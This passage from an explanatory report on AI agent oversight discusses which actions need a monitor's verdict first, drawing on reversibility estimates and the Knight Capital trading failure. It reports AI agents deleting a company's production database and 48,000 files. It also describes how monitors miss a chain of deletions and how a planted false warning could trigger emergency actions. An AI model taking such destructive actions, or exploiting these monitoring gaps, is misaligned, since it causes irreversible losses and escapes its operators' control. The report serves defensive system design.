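Deleting copies is harder, because the harm of each step depends on the steps before it. If an agent deletes seven daily backups one by one, the first six deletions do little damage, but the seventh destroys the only remaining copy. A monitor that reads the list of backups only once, at the start, can approve all seven because the list shows six other copies each time. A fresh verdict catches the last deletion because the monitor sees that no other copy is left.

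*POLAR* gives a sequence of actions the same reversibility score as its least reversible step. This sensibly marks a sequence as irreversible if any step is, but it also marks seven deletions as reversible if each one looks reversible alone, even if their combined effect is not. This gap is common. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act and named limits on combined actions as one of the two main unsolved problems.

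The order of actions also matters. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues for letting agents hold back when they are unsure, notes that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections are possible later. If an agent moving a website deletes the old server first, every later mistake is harder to recover from because nobody can switch back. The estimate of *U* for that deletion should include the loss of this fallback, and the simplest remedy is to postpone the deletion until the new server has worked for a few days.

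### Disclosure

The permanent harm from most actions grows over time, so a fast monitor can still help after the action has run. Disclosure leaves much less time, because deleting an email does not help once a competitor has read the price list in it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can delete the message.

Reading confidential data usually doesn't have to wait. *Revisable by Design* separates what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world, and notes that the runtime can always roll back the agent's knowledge by cutting text from its context. If an agent opens a salary file by mistake, the runtime can remove the contents before the next step. The commit point comes later, at the first action that could send the salaries outside, so that is the action to check, as Waghmare and Sufi's guard does.

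Side effects make it harder to decide which actions must wait. When an agent comments on a public software project, the website may email the comment to hundreds of subscribers within seconds. Waghmare and Sufi classify a change by its main effect and ignore incidental notifications, but they acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance. A monitor can judge such actions better by their content than by the tool used. For example, a comment that contains a password discloses it, whether the agent meant the comment as an email or as a note in the project's records.

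### When people are wrong about what they can undo

The formula assumes that someone can estimate *U* before the action runs, but people often misjudge it. At PocketOS, the company whose database an agent deleted in nine seconds, the data and the recent backups were on the same storage volume. According to *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the agent deleted the volume to fix a mismatch in login credentials, using an access token that the company hadn't realised could do this. The company eventually recovered the data, so the permanent loss was smaller than it first seemed, but nobody could have counted on that beforehand. A backup should lower the estimate of *U* only if it would survive the action.

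An action can also affect more than its stated target. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* covers the 103-second deletion described in the first section. A junction is a folder that links to another folder, so a command to empty it may delete files elsewhere. A monitor that reads only the command would miss the linked folder and underestimate both *H* and *U*.

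No single label for "close tab" could be right in every case, because whether a draft can be recovered depends on the browser and the editor. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab, and reopened it with the browser's own command. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. Editors with formatting buttons came back empty in all three browsers.

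Their work also shows how unreliable labels are. The researchers compared their own classification of 481 tools with one based on the tool makers' labels, and the two differed for 118 tools. For 20 of these, the makers' labels would have let a call run where the researchers' classification required approval. One of the researchers, assisted by an AI model, then rated a sample of 148 tools again. The new rating matched the researchers' original classification for only 75 tools, was stricter for 67 and was more lenient for six. This was not an independent test, but it suggests that a dependable list of reversible actions may be hard to produce.

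An operator can account for this doubt in the formula by letting *r* be the chance that a supposedly reversible action is irreversible. The expected permanent harm is then *r* × *H*. With the 30-second wait and the $50,000 harm used earlier, waiting is worthwhile if *r* is above 19% when the chance of harm is one in 10,000, and above 9% when it is one in 1,000. So the runtime should treat a familiar edit in a tested project as reversible and hold an unfamiliar command that might delete something.

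### Checks before orders reach the market

The question of which fast actions should wait for a check arose in stock trading long before AI agents existed. By 2010, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity, bypassing the broker's own systems. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, illustrates the risk of a late check with a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program has placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

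The SEC therefore required brokers to check orders before they reach the market. The checks must reject orders that exceed credit or capital limits, either alone or combined with other orders. According to SEC guidance, they must also reject duplicates and orders of the wrong price or size, judged one by one or over a short period. Surveillance staff must still receive reports of completed trades immediately so that they can review them afterward.

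With limited exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't loosen the limits on its own orders. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, criticises firms that let staff raise limits during the day without prior approval, or that fail to restore the old limit afterwards. Either practice would also weaken an agent's monitor.

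The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US stock trading, lacked an adequate check at the last step. In July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers that split customers' orders and sent the pieces to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and that server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on. A change in 2005 had also disconnected the counter that signaled to the old function when an order was complete.

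When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and $3.15 billion in others. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

From about 8:01 that morning, nearly an hour and a half before trading began, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the faulty function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. A faster monitor would have made no difference, because the emails triggered no action on the servers and nobody was responsible for responding to them.

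Senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building up in one account when the market opened. Their main monitoring tool tracked only completed trades, sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind and gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop orders. If the positions had grown steadily, they would have passed that limit in about a second.

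Knight had checks earlier in the process, and the 212 customer orders were legitimate. The error arose later, when the server turned them into millions of orders. A coding agent creates the same problem when a monitor approves a script that then makes thousands of calls. The SEC's order suggests a simple control that Knight lacked, which is comparing the orders leaving the server with those that had entered it. A runtime could similarly count a script's actions and stop it when the count exceeds what the monitor approved.

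Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday. The SEC noted that Knight had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. Knight made fixes to that system but did not broadly review its protection against erroneous orders.

The trading rule is good evidence that a fast industry can work with blocking checks, but those checks are mostly arithmetic. A computer can compare an order with a capital limit almost instantly, whereas an AI monitor may need seconds to judge whether a user wanted a deletion. The precedent therefore applies best to checks on budgets, counts and permissions. A rule is also not enough by itself, since Knight's losses came after this one took effect. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC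 (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### When waiting does the harm

In an emergency, damage continues while the agent waits for a verdict. Suppose thieves are using a company's leaked payment key to take $1,000 a minute, and an agent wants to disable the key. There is a one in 50 chance that the agent has the wrong key, in which case disabling it would lose the company $5,000 in sales. Waiting 30 seconds for a verdict would save at most $100 on average and cost $500, so the agent should disable the key immediately.

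Deleting the whole payment account would also stop the thieves, but it could destroy records that the company needs, so *H* and *U* are much larger. The operator should therefore approve a short list of reversible emergency actions in advance, such as disabling a key, pausing sales or disconnecting a server, and require the agent to wait for a fresh verdict before taking any other action.

The agent should not be able to declare an emergency itself. A web page could contain a false warning of an attack, and an agent that trusted the warning could use its emergency powers to shut down a healthy system. An alarm outside the agent's control, such as one triggered by a sudden rise in failed payments, should unlock the emergency actions for only a few minutes. A monitor should then review whatever the agent did, ahead of routine work.

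Repairing a running system needs more caution than stopping it. While Knight's servers were still trading, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Those servers then ran the old function as well, and the losses grew. Disconnecting the servers would have stopped the orders while staff looked for the cause, but Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. An agent's operator can write down in advance which alarm justifies disconnecting the agent, who may do so without asking permission, and which repairs must wait until it has stopped.
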